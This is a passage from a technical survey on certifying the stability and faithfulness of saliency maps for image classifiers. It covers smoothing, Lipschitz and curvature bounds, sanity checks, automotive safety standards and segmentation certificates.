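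The factor √d makes it hard to keep the noisy copies close to the original image. For the noise on a traffic-sign image to have a typical ℓ2 size of only 0.05, σ must be about 0.0006, which makes M about 1,330. For a map of length 0.5, the 30-degree radius then falls from 0.078 to 0.0002. A useful certificate therefore requires averaging over images that are much farther from the original than the perturbations it covers.

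Ye and Farnia use "stability" to mean that maps stay similar when the training data change, rather than when the input changes. They prove that their bound on the error from changing one training image falls as σ rises. To test this, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images, then compared the networks' maps for the same test images. Each smoothed map used 100 noisy copies and a σ of 0.15 times the pixel range. In the next table, similarity is the structural similarity index, and overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 lists divided by the number in either.

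| Map | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for gradient maps, but the two networks still agreed on few of the most important pixels. The fidelity error rose steadily with σ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for investigating why a particular network misclassified an image, and more for using maps to learn about the data. A developer checking a road-sign classifier usually wants to understand a particular network's errors, and the certificate is weakest for that purpose.

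### Top-k certificates without a Lipschitz constant

The derivation uses L only to limit the length of each vector in the average. Any other limit would work, so the same method can certify maps of networks whose Lipschitz constant is unknown or very large. For example, rescaling each noisy copy's gradient to length 1 before averaging would make the bound hold with L = 1 for any network, but the map would no longer be the gradient of the smoothed score.

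Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, rescale each entry of the saliency map to lie between 0 and 1. Averaging any function with values in that range over Gaussian noise makes it Lipschitz. For noise with standard deviation σ, a lemma in *GREAT Score* (2023) gives a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π)/σ, but Levine and colleagues use a tighter bound. If h is the average value of an entry, then changing the input by at most ε in Euclidean distance changes Φ⁻¹(h) by at most ε/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

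For example, if two entries have averages of 0.9 and 0.6, the converted values are 1.28 and 0.25. Each can move towards the other by at most ε/σ, so their order cannot change while ε is less than σ times half the difference between them. With σ = 0.25, that radius is 0.129.

A counting argument turns such comparisons into a certificate for the overlap between two top-k lists. Suppose k = 100, and the 60th-ranked entry provably stays above the 140th. Then at least 60 of the original top 100 remain in the top 100. If fewer remained, at least one of the original top 60 would have dropped out, and at least 41 new entries would have come in. Only 39 entries were originally ranked from 101 to 139, so at least one new entry would have come from rank 140 or lower and overtaken an entry from the top 60, which contradicts the proof.

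Sampling again weakens the result. To cover all n entries of the map with probability p, Levine and colleagues allow each average an error of

c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q)),

where q is the number of noisy copies. For a 224 by 224 colour image and p = 0.95, c is 0.395 with 50 copies, so two entries must differ by at least 0.79 before the program can certify their order. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031. In the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.6, this reduces the radius from 0.129 to 0.098.

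Even 8,192 noisy copies gave no useful certificates for ordinary gradient maps on ImageNet, because scaling the largest entry to 1 leaves most of the others small and close together. Levine and colleagues therefore introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad. For each copy, it sets the entries with the largest gradients, a fixed fraction of the total, to 1 and the rest to 0. An entry's average is the share of copies in which its gradient was among the largest. This increases the gaps between entries but discards their magnitudes.

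The method certified part of the top 20% of entries on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.03. Levine and colleagues plot the certified overlap that 60% of images reached or exceeded at different degrees of sparsification. A variant that kept the relative sizes of the larger entries certified almost nothing unless it also set the top 1% to the same value. With that change, it did only slightly worse than the fully sparsified maps.

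Individual entries can also be certified. If sparsification keeps the top 10% of entries and an entry is in this group for at least half of the noisy copies, it provably stays in roughly the top 20%, provided that the perturbation is much smaller than the noise and there are many copies. This is because the averages of all the entries sum to 10% of the number of entries, so at most 20% of entries can have an average of one half or more.

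*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) analyses the same kind of smoothing with tools from data privacy and reports a significantly tighter bound on the top-k overlap.

### Certificates for individual pixels

A user can't tell from an overlap of 60% which highlighted pixels are reliable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by treating the map as a segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class. A pixel is "important" if it ranks in the top K% of the map and "unimportant" otherwise. The program computes the map for 100 noisy copies of the image. It certifies a pixel's class if it can establish from these samples that the pixel would receive that class in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, it abstains.

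The radius follows from the rule that Levine and colleagues use. A share of 75% corresponds to a z-score of 0.674, and a perturbation of size ε lowers this score by at most ε/σ. The share of noisy copies that give the pixel its certified class therefore stays above one half while ε is below 0.674σ. With σ = 0.15, the radius is 0.10. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require σ of about 0.25 and 0.33. Within the radius, the share can still fall below 75%, so a program that repeated the test on the perturbed image might abstain.

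A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more samples. At a threshold of 95%, no method certified any pixels because 100 copies are too few. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95% would get the same class in all 100 copies with probability 0.6%, which is above the permitted error of 0.1%, so even a unanimous result is not enough. The program would need at least 135 copies.

Anani and colleagues applied the method to 12 kinds of saliency map on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, a wide ResNet-50, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 images, chosen at random from those that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. The maps included gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE, several versions of CAM, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules instead of derivatives. They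 computed each map for the input pixels and for the last spatial layer, then enlarged the coarse maps from that layer to the size of the image.

On ResNet-18, gradient maps, integrated gradients and two related methods had certified shares close to zero at the input pixels. RISE had the highest share, followed by LRP. Shares were generally higher at the last layer, where a map has fewer independent positions. Larger radii lowered the shares for most methods.

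The localisation test uses a 2 by 2 grid of four images from different classes, and each method explains one of those classes. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that lie in that class's quarter of the grid, so random placement gives 25%. With K = 10%, RISE, LRP and occlusion scored close to 100% for input pixels, as did CAM and Grad-CAM at the last layer.

A high certified share and good localisation did not always occur together. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradient maps had one of the highest certified shares but localised no better than chance, because they showed almost the same grid pattern for every image. At the input pixels, plain gradient maps had the best localisation score at radius 0.10, but almost none of their pixels could be certified. Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance. None of the five classifiers has a built-in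 Lipschitz bound, so the near-zero certified shares for input-pixel gradient maps may not apply to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose plain gradient maps are less noisy.

### Run-time cost

A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. The next table compares this with the computation needed for an averaged map of one image.

| Certificate | Computation for one map |
|---|---|
| Curvature bound on a smooth network | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
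| Averaged gradient of a Lipschitz network | 1,000 to 100,000 of each |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 8,192 of each |
| Pixel certificates for gradient maps | 100 of each |
| Pixel certificates for RISE | 600,000 forward passes |

The RISE figure is so high because Anani and colleagues compute 100 maps, each with 6,000 random masks. The passes can run in parallel, but processing 30 camera images a second would still require at least 30,000 backward passes a second for the averaged gradient.

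With a Lipschitz-bounded network, an engineer knows the limit of 0.16 before processing any images, because it depends only on L, σ and ε. The engineer needs sampling only to display the map and measure its length. The other two sampling methods must estimate averages for every image before they can certify anything.

### Certificates against masking

Multiplicative smoothing, introduced in 2023, certifies the stability of the predicted label rather than of the saliency map. The method takes an explanation that selects some features, usually patches of the image, and hides the rest. The explanation is stable if revealing a few more features does not change the label. To prove this, the method keeps each visible feature at random with probability λ and averages the classifier's outputs over many random choices. One additional feature can affect the output only when the method keeps it, so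 it changes each average class probability by at most λ. The label therefore cannot change with up to margin/(2λ) additional features. With λ = 0.25 and a margin of 0.5, that is one feature.

A 2025 successor no longer requires every possible addition to leave the label unchanged. It uses sampling to estimate how often the label stays the same when a given number of random features are revealed, so it can work with the original classifier.

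Both methods keep the image and the explanation fixed and vary only which features are visible. A saliency map that highlights a "no entry" sign could pass such a test because the classifier can recognise the sign without the rest of the image, but a small change to the pixels could still make the map highlight the trees instead.

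## Checking that a stable map is also faithful

A program that displays the same grey square for every image has an infinite explanation radius, because no perturbation can change the square. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that a constant explanation is the best possible one if stability is the only criterion. The gradient map of a linear score w·x also has an infinite explanation radius, since the gradient is w at every image. But this map is exact, because multiplying each weight by the change in its input and adding the results gives the change in the score. The grey square and the exact map get the same stability certificate, so an engineer needs other evidence that a map is faithful.

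### Maps that ignore the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot explain what the network learned.

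"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency methods on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies the average gradient by the image (minus the baseline), so the bird is visible even when the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures that closely resemble some saliency maps.

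A Lipschitz bound does not help check whether a stable map is faithful. An untrained network built from Cayley or similar layers has the same L as a trained one, so the limits on how much a class activation map or an averaged map can change apply equally to both. The ten-layer curvature bound of M = 10 also applies to both, because it depends only on the activations and weight norms.

### Gradients that do not affect the decision

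Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this fact to show that score gradients can be changed arbitrarily. Adding any function g(x) to every score adds the gradient of g to each score's gradient, but the labels, probabilities and training loss stay the same.

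*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the pre-softmax scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

A network can have this fault even with a Lipschitz bound and zero curvature. For example, a network with the two scores x₁/2 + x₂/√2 and −x₁/2 + x₂/√2 is linear and 1-Lipschitz. The gradient of its first score is (0.5, 0.71), so the map ranks x₂ above x₁, although x₂ adds equally to both scores and so has no effect on the label or the probabilities. The map is perfectly stable, so a certificate would hold at any radius.

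The Lipschitz bound limits the shared part of the gradient more tightly as the number of classes grows. If a small step changes all C scores by the same amount, the list of scores moves √C times as far as each score. When the whole list has Lipschitz constant L, the shared part therefore has length at most L/√C, which for L = 1 is 0.32 with ten classes and 0.03 with 1,000. It can still dominate the map if the part specific to one class is even shorter. Using the gradient of the margin removes the shared part completely.

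Srinivas and Fleuret describe a second problem: adding a tiny sine wave of very high frequency to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient greatly. A curvature bound does help here. Suppose the margins of two networks differ by at most ε everywhere near an image, and each has a curvature constant of at most M. Comparing the margins a short distance either side of the image shows that their gradients differ by at most 2√(εM), which is 0.2 for ε = 0.001 and M = 10. A Lipschitz bound of L alone allows a difference of 2L, because a sawtooth function can have steep sides however small its height.

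If score gradients can be arbitrary, the orderly gradient maps of ordinary networks need an explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. On CIFAR-100, training that improved this implicit model made the gradient maps more orderly, as did penalizing the gradient's length. The clean maps of 1-Lipschitz networks may have the same origin. If so, a map for a "no entry" sign partly shows what such signs look like, and not only what makes the network choose that label over another.

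### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can learn from an attribution how the output responds to changes in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

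The theorem treats the user's decision as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates under the two hypotheses, each measured on the model where the test does worst. Their sum is at most 1 for any test that uses only the attribution, and a coin flip also achieves a sum of 1. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include certain simple piecewise linear functions.

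Two functions of a single input show why. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Function A stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises with slope 1. Function B rises from 0 with slope 1 until the input reaches 0.75, then falls with slope −1. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual input, so a complete method must attribute 0.5 to the input in both cases, even though a small increase in the input would raise A and lower B.

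Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, so the theorem still applies under a Lipschitz bound, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. A bound M on the curvature can avoid the theorem in principle, because the average gradient along the path from the baseline then differs from the gradient at the image by at most M/2 times the length of the path. For a 48 by 48 colour image with every value at 0.5 and a black baseline, the path has length 41.6, so guaranteeing a difference below 0.5 requires an M of at most 0.024, which makes the network almost linear.

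The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. They don't say how small, but we can work this out from a curvature bound M, because the gradient's prediction of the change in score for a perturbation of size ε is wrong by at most Mε²/2. In the ten-layer example, where M = 10 and the gradient has length 0.5, the gradient predicts that a perturbation of size 0.025 changes the score by at most 0.0125, and the error is at most a quarter of that. At size 0.1, the bound on the error is as large as the largest predicted change. A curvature bound is therefore evidence of faithfulness as well as stability, but only for small changes.

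In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing on almost every task. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests covered single pixels, whose effects are tiny, so they are weak evidence about maps of whole regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly by running the model many times. A known Lipschitz constant makes this reliable. If changing a feature to some value changes the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by 0.01, every value within 0.01 of it also has some effect, so random trials will eventually find one. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially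 with the number of features, so the method can't replace a saliency map for a whole image.

### When an unstable map is right

An unstable saliency map may accurately reflect an unstable network. Ghorbani and colleagues raise this objection to their own paper's title. They write that the map "*correctly* captures the infinitesimal sensitivity" at both the original and the perturbed image, and they attribute the difference between the maps to the network's fragility.

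The function 5 + max(x₁, x₂) illustrates both their point and its limits. At (1.01, 1.00), the map (1, 0) is correct for small changes, because changing the second input slightly has no effect. For larger changes, the map is misleading. According to the map, lowering the first input by 0.5 should lower the score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.01 because the second input becomes the larger one. Whether an unstable map is faithful therefore depends on the size of the changes the user cares about.

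The preprint *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines infidelity as the error in predicting output changes from the saliency map, and robust infidelity as the worst such error over nearby images. It proves that robust infidelity can't be small if the map is much more sensitive to perturbations than the model's output is.

An engineer can repair an unstable map by changing the network or by smoothing only the map. Changing the network, for example by training it for low curvature, can stop the features it depends on from switching between nearby images. Smoothing the map leaves the network's behaviour as erratic as before but hides this from the user. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argues that the gradient maps of ReLU networks look grainy because the networks rely on fine detail in the image, and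 that SmoothGrad removes the grain by explaining a surrogate rather than the network itself. A developer who wants to know whether a sign classifier relies on fine texture would therefore lose the evidence by smoothing the map.

### Whether stability costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". For other models, combining the model with a smoothing kernel makes the explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support their theory with tests of six explanation methods on four network architectures.

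For gradient maps, a Lipschitz bound on the scores is not enough to make a model robust in this sense. For example, the function 5 + max(x₁, x₂) is Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps where x₁ = x₂. Lipschitz-bounded networks are also usually less accurate than unconstrained ones.

Later work, including the noise experiments of Ye and Farnia, mostly supports the trade-off for smoothing. *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) argues that desirable properties of explanations conflict more often than they support each other, and that existing methods don't let the user control the balance between them. It therefore computes explanations by optimising faithfulness and robustness directly.

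The loss of faithfulness also depends on how one measures it. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA, which stabilises maps by sampling and statistical testing. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanation methods on conventional measures, but raised it considerably on the paper's own measures, which also account for perturbed inputs. This is unsurprising, since those measures give higher scores to stable maps, which MeTFA is designed to produce.

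*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. That is plausible if one has already ruled out maps that don't depend on the model. Otherwise, the grey square is a counterexample.

### Whether maps help people find errors

Even a faithful map is of little use if the person looking at it draws the wrong conclusion. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment on whether explanations help people understand a classifier, InceptionV1, that learned to tell huskies from wolves using a biased set of photographs. Participants studied examples of its predictions and then predicted its output on new images. Someone who just named the animal would do badly, because the classifier did not always respond to the animal.

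One group saw explanations during training, another saw none, and a third saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier. Any highlighted picture might make people look more carefully, so explanations have to help more than the third group's maps before the benefit can be attributed to their content.

Medical imaging provides a more practical test. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines whether saliency maps reveal wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence does. It measures how strongly Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP concentrate importance on the chest, and tests whether using this measure alongside confidence improves error detection at hospitals that did not supply the training data. Confidence is also the right comparison for vehicles, because it is available without computing a map. The study also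 cites a randomised trial in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

These experiments concern ordinary saliency maps. Whether people detect more errors with a certified map is still unknown, and a stable but unfaithful map could make them more confident in a wrong prediction.

### Four checks before relying on a map

In the weight randomisation test, the engineer replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from last to first, and computes the map after each change. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the random weights should go through the same parameterisation as the trained ones, so that L stays the same and only the learned content disappears. The map fails if it still resembles the original when all the weights are random. The comparison should use both signed and absolute values, because Adebayo and colleagues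 found that the two can disagree.

Passing this check proves little, because a program that turned the weights into random noise and displayed the noise would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the images. If each image contains only one object, a trained and a random network may both highlight it. In tasks with several objects, only one of which determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomisation tests to object detectors, which are closer to the systems used in vehicles than image classifiers are.

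In a deletion test, the engineer covers the highest-ranked regions first and records how quickly the margin falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order. The map fails if its order does no better than a random one. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* reports both kinds of measures alongside its stability results. Serrurier and colleagues' fidelity scores for 1-Lipschitz networks come from a related test.

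Srinivas and Fleuret warn against using a single class score in these tests, because adding the same function to every class score changes the result but not the decision. They recommend using probabilities or accuracy instead, and the margin also avoids this problem. A more basic weakness is that covered images look unlike the training images, so the network may respond to the grey patch itself. The test also favours occlusion maps, because they are made by measuring the effect of covering each region.

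An engineer can test whether a map is faithful by training the network on images with a small added patch that reveals the label, then checking whether the map highlights the patch. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compares saliency methods this way. Their ranking depended on whether the maps explained the network's probabilities or its scores. Methods based on class activation maps tended to do better with probabilities, methods based on integration did better with scores, and the results of gradient methods fluctuated between the two. The engineer should therefore test the exact map the vehicle will use.

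A map fails if the network relies on an artificial patch but the map highlights something else. To check that the network relies on the patch, the engineer changes it and sees whether the predicted label changes too. The patch can't be too faint in a 1-Lipschitz network, because overcoming a margin of 0.2 takes an ℓ2 change of at least 0.141. Spread evenly over a 5 by 5 colour patch, that is about 4 steps out of 255 in every colour value. A map that finds such a compact patch may still miss a natural shortcut that is spread across the image, such as the weather or the type of road.

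An engineer can train two networks on the same data, one with the Lipschitz or curvature constraint and one without, and repeat the other checks on both. If the constrained network's maps look cleaner but do no better in deletion tests or at finding planted shortcuts, the constraint has not improved the explanation. If the two networks rely on different features, the constrained network's maps also cannot be used to explain the unconstrained one.

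In this comparison, a map can score better just because its network is more robust, since a robust network keeps its accuracy longer when any pixels disappear. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore took gradient maps from four differently trained networks and used each to choose which pixels to delete for the same ordinary ResNet-18. They removed the least important pixels first and measured how well accuracy held up. Maps from the network trained with a gradient-length penalty did better than the ordinary network's own gradient maps, so they identified unimportant pixels better. But because a map from a different network can do well in a deletion test, a good score does not prove that the map shows how the tested network reached its decision.

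## Applying the certificates to vehicle and robot perception

Developers, safety assessors, crash investigators and programs that monitor the network while the vehicle drives could all use certified saliency maps, but in different ways.

A developer looks for shortcuts that a classifier has learned, such as recognising "no entry" signs by the grey pole beneath them. If the saliency map highlights the pole, the explanation radius shows whether it would also do so for slightly different images or only for that exact image. An assessor who reads the safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, needs to be able to recompute the radius with trustworthy code, because a flawed program can certify a fragile network.

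After a crash, an investigator recomputes the saliency map from a stored image, which compression may have altered. If the alteration is smaller than the explanation radius, the recomputed map is provably within the tolerance of the map at the time of the crash. However, compression that typically changes each value of a 32 by 32 colour image by two grey levels alters the image by about 0.43 in ℓ2 norm, which is more than most of the radii calculated so far. The vehicle would therefore have to store the network's input without loss.

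A run-time monitor checks the network during the drive and can trigger a fallback, such as slowing down. At 30 images a second, it has 33 milliseconds per image, which is enough time to compute a label radius from a Lipschitz bound but not thousands of noisy gradient maps. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor called FAME that compares a system's behaviour with formal specifications and logs violations. Such a monitor could also log the label radius. A small radius would only be a warning, because the network may be right even when the proof is weak.

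### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when low sun blinds a camera. Neither explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026).

ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Robustness and explainability are among the problems it addresses, and *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation among its recommended measures. The detailed discussion of the properties is in an "informative" annex,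 which offers guidance but sets no requirements. A manufacturer could address robustness and explainability separately without testing whether the explanations are robust.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria for explanations from these three documents and AMLAS, a guide to machine-learning safety. The criteria cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. None of the criteria for hazard identification, data management, run-time monitoring or incident investigation requires an explanation to stay the same under small changes to the image. At those stages, a certified map would support an argument the manufacturer chooses to make, but would not meet a specific requirement.

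They then scored six kinds of explanation by whether their output could meet each criterion, regardless of quality. Grad-CAM did worst, failing 14 of the 19 criteria and fully meeting only two. For example, one criterion requires a directed chain from a triggering condition to hazardous behaviour, which a heatmap cannot represent. A stability certificate does not help with this, because it does not change what a heatmap can represent.

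These scores depend on a strict reading of the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "causal" as a claim about what would happen after an intervention, and acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. Their test also shows that a method can produce the right kind of output but get the content wrong. In a fitted causal model of 1,996 real driving clips, only three of seven image disturbances affected the planned trajectory, but a direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed effects for all seven.

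They did not score occlusion maps, which may meet some of the criteria better than Grad-CAM does. Covering a region and measuring the change in the network's output score is an intervention, which is one of the criteria, although it changes the network's input and not the road. It also measures the size of an effect, which is another criterion, and a Lipschitz bound limits how much that size can change.

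### CORGI, a certificate for traffic signs

CORGI, Gu and colleagues' method, certifies saliency maps of real traffic signs. It proves that the k highest-ranked positions of a class activation map stay the same under every perturbation up to a given ℓ∞ size, but it does not certify gradient maps.

An existing program, CNN-Cert, computes lower and upper bounds on every activation in the last convolutional layer for all perturbations up to a chosen size δ. CORGI combines these bounds with the weights of the predicted class. To find the lowest possible value at a position of the map, it uses the lower bound of each activation with a positive weight and the upper bound of each activation with a negative weight. For example, suppose two filters have weights 2 and −1, and their activations lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and between 0.1 and 0.3. The map's value at that position lies between 2 · 0.5 − 0.3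 = 0.7 and 2 · 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

The top k positions cannot change if the smallest lower bound among them is at least as large as the largest upper bound among the other positions. CORGI uses binary search to find the largest δ that passes this test. The published pseudocode swaps the two branches of the search, so it would raise δ after every failure and return a radius of 1 for almost any image. The reported radii are far smaller, so the program used in the experiments presumably has the branches in the correct order.

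Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on a German dataset of more than 50,000 traffic-sign images in 43 classes. Their network has four convolutional layers with 8, 8, 16 and 16 filters and is about 92% accurate. Its class activation map has 576 positions (24 by 24), and they certified the top 15.

For a sample "no entry" sign, the certified radius was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of one grey level. Pixels in an ordinary digital image can only change by whole grey levels, so no other such image lies within the radius.

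To see how much of this was due to a loose proof, they attacked the maps of 100 "no entry" and 100 "priority road" signs with a version of Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack. The smallest successful attack was typically 5.0 times the certified radius for "no entry" signs and 4.7 times for "priority road" signs. Results were similar for five other classes. The plotted ratios leave out nine images, eight of them "no entry" signs, for which the attack needed more than about 20 times the certified radius. The attack used the maps of a softplus copy of the network, so its results are not strict upper bounds for the original ReLU network.

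Even so, the comparison suggests that a perfect proof would not give a large radius, since five times 0.0009 would be little more than one grey level. The condition is partly responsible, because it fails as soon as the positions ranked 15th and 16th swap order. When Gu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 50, both the certified radius and the smallest successful attack increased with the gap between the k-th value and the next. They also tried a looser condition, which allows the original top k to fall anywhere within a longer list. Making the list slightly longer raised the radius considerably, but further increases helped less.

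CORGI does not certify the label, but its radius was almost always smaller than the label radius. The method took about a minute per image even for this small network. Gu and colleagues write that it does not yet scale to the networks and image sizes used in vehicles.

They also prove a version based on Lipschitz constants, in which the radius is the gap between two map values divided by the local Lipschitz constant of their difference. They did not test it because the available estimates of that constant were very loose or slow to compute. A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound avoids this problem because L and the class weights already limit how much the map can change.

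However, to match CORGI's radius on a 48 by 48 image, an ℓ2 certificate would have to cover a perturbation of size 0.075. For a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor and class weights of length 1, that requires a gap of 0.106 between the 15th and 16th positions. A gap this large is unlikely between neighbouring ranks but plausible between regions, such as the sign and the trees.

### From a sign to a camera frame

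A hypothetical classifier for 32 by 32 colour images of signs has L = 1. For one "no entry" image, its margin is 0.6, so the label radius is 0.424. The gradient map for that image has an explanation radius of 0.025 for a tolerance of 30 degrees, as in the earlier ten-layer network.

Raising all 3,072 values in the image by one grey level is a change that nobody could see, and it has an ℓ2 size of √3,072 / 255, or 0.217. For a change of this size, the certificate guarantees the label but not the saliency map. The explanation radius covers a one-level change only if it affects at most 40 values. Raising every value by two levels has size 0.435, which is just outside the label radius as well.

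Even the camera's rounding error can exceed the explanation radius. Rounding each value to the nearest grey level gives a typical error of 0.29 of a level, which adds up to 0.063 in ℓ2 over the whole image. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that the map for the digital image is close to the map for the unrounded one. The map may still be stable, but showing this would require a tighter proof.

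The problem is worse for a full camera frame. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, and raising each by one grey level changes the image by 9.8 in ℓ2 norm. This is 23 times the label radius and about 390 times the explanation radius. If the radii stayed the same, the label certificate would cover a uniform change of only 0.04 grey levels.

Better training cannot fully close this gap if the sign still occupies only 32 by 32 pixels of the frame. Suppose repainting it as a different sign changes a fifth of its values by half the brightness range. The two frames are then 12.4 apart, so in any network that distinguishes the signs, their label radii add up to at most 12.4 and cannot both reach 9.8.

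Classifying a cropped image of the sign avoids this limit, because changes elsewhere in the frame no longer count. But the certificate for the crop holds only if the crop's position is fixed. If another network sets the crop, a perturbation may move it, so the engineer needs a separate certificate for that network. L also has to include any resizing.

### Segmentation

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained such networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds and tested them on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes photographed from a car. They certified the predicted classes, not saliency maps. Massena (2026) notes in *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that researchers design and test most certification methods only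 for classification.

Every pixel has its own margin and therefore its own label radius. A simple certificate would give up every pixel whose radius is smaller than the perturbation. Massena and colleagues obtain a better one from the fact that the scores of all pixels together can move by at most L times the size of the perturbation. An attacker has to divide this movement among the pixels. To change pixels with radii r₁, r₂ and so on with a perturbation of size ε, the attacker needs

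r₁² + r₂² + … ≤ ε².

The program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until the total exceeds ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of size 0.1 could change at most 100 pixels, though any pixel could be among them.

The next table compares this method with randomized smoothing on images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Certified accuracy is the share of pixels that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation of the given size. The smoothing results use an unconstrained network and 100 images.

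| ℓ2 size | Method | Certified accuracy | Forward passes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 53.5% | 60 | 60 s |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 38.9% | 60 | 60 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

Smoothing is slightly better with enough samples, but only the Lipschitz bound is fast enough for a moving vehicle. Anani's *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation Using Randomized Smoothing* reduces the number of pixels that smoothing leaves uncertified by certifying a coarser class where the exact one is too uncertain.

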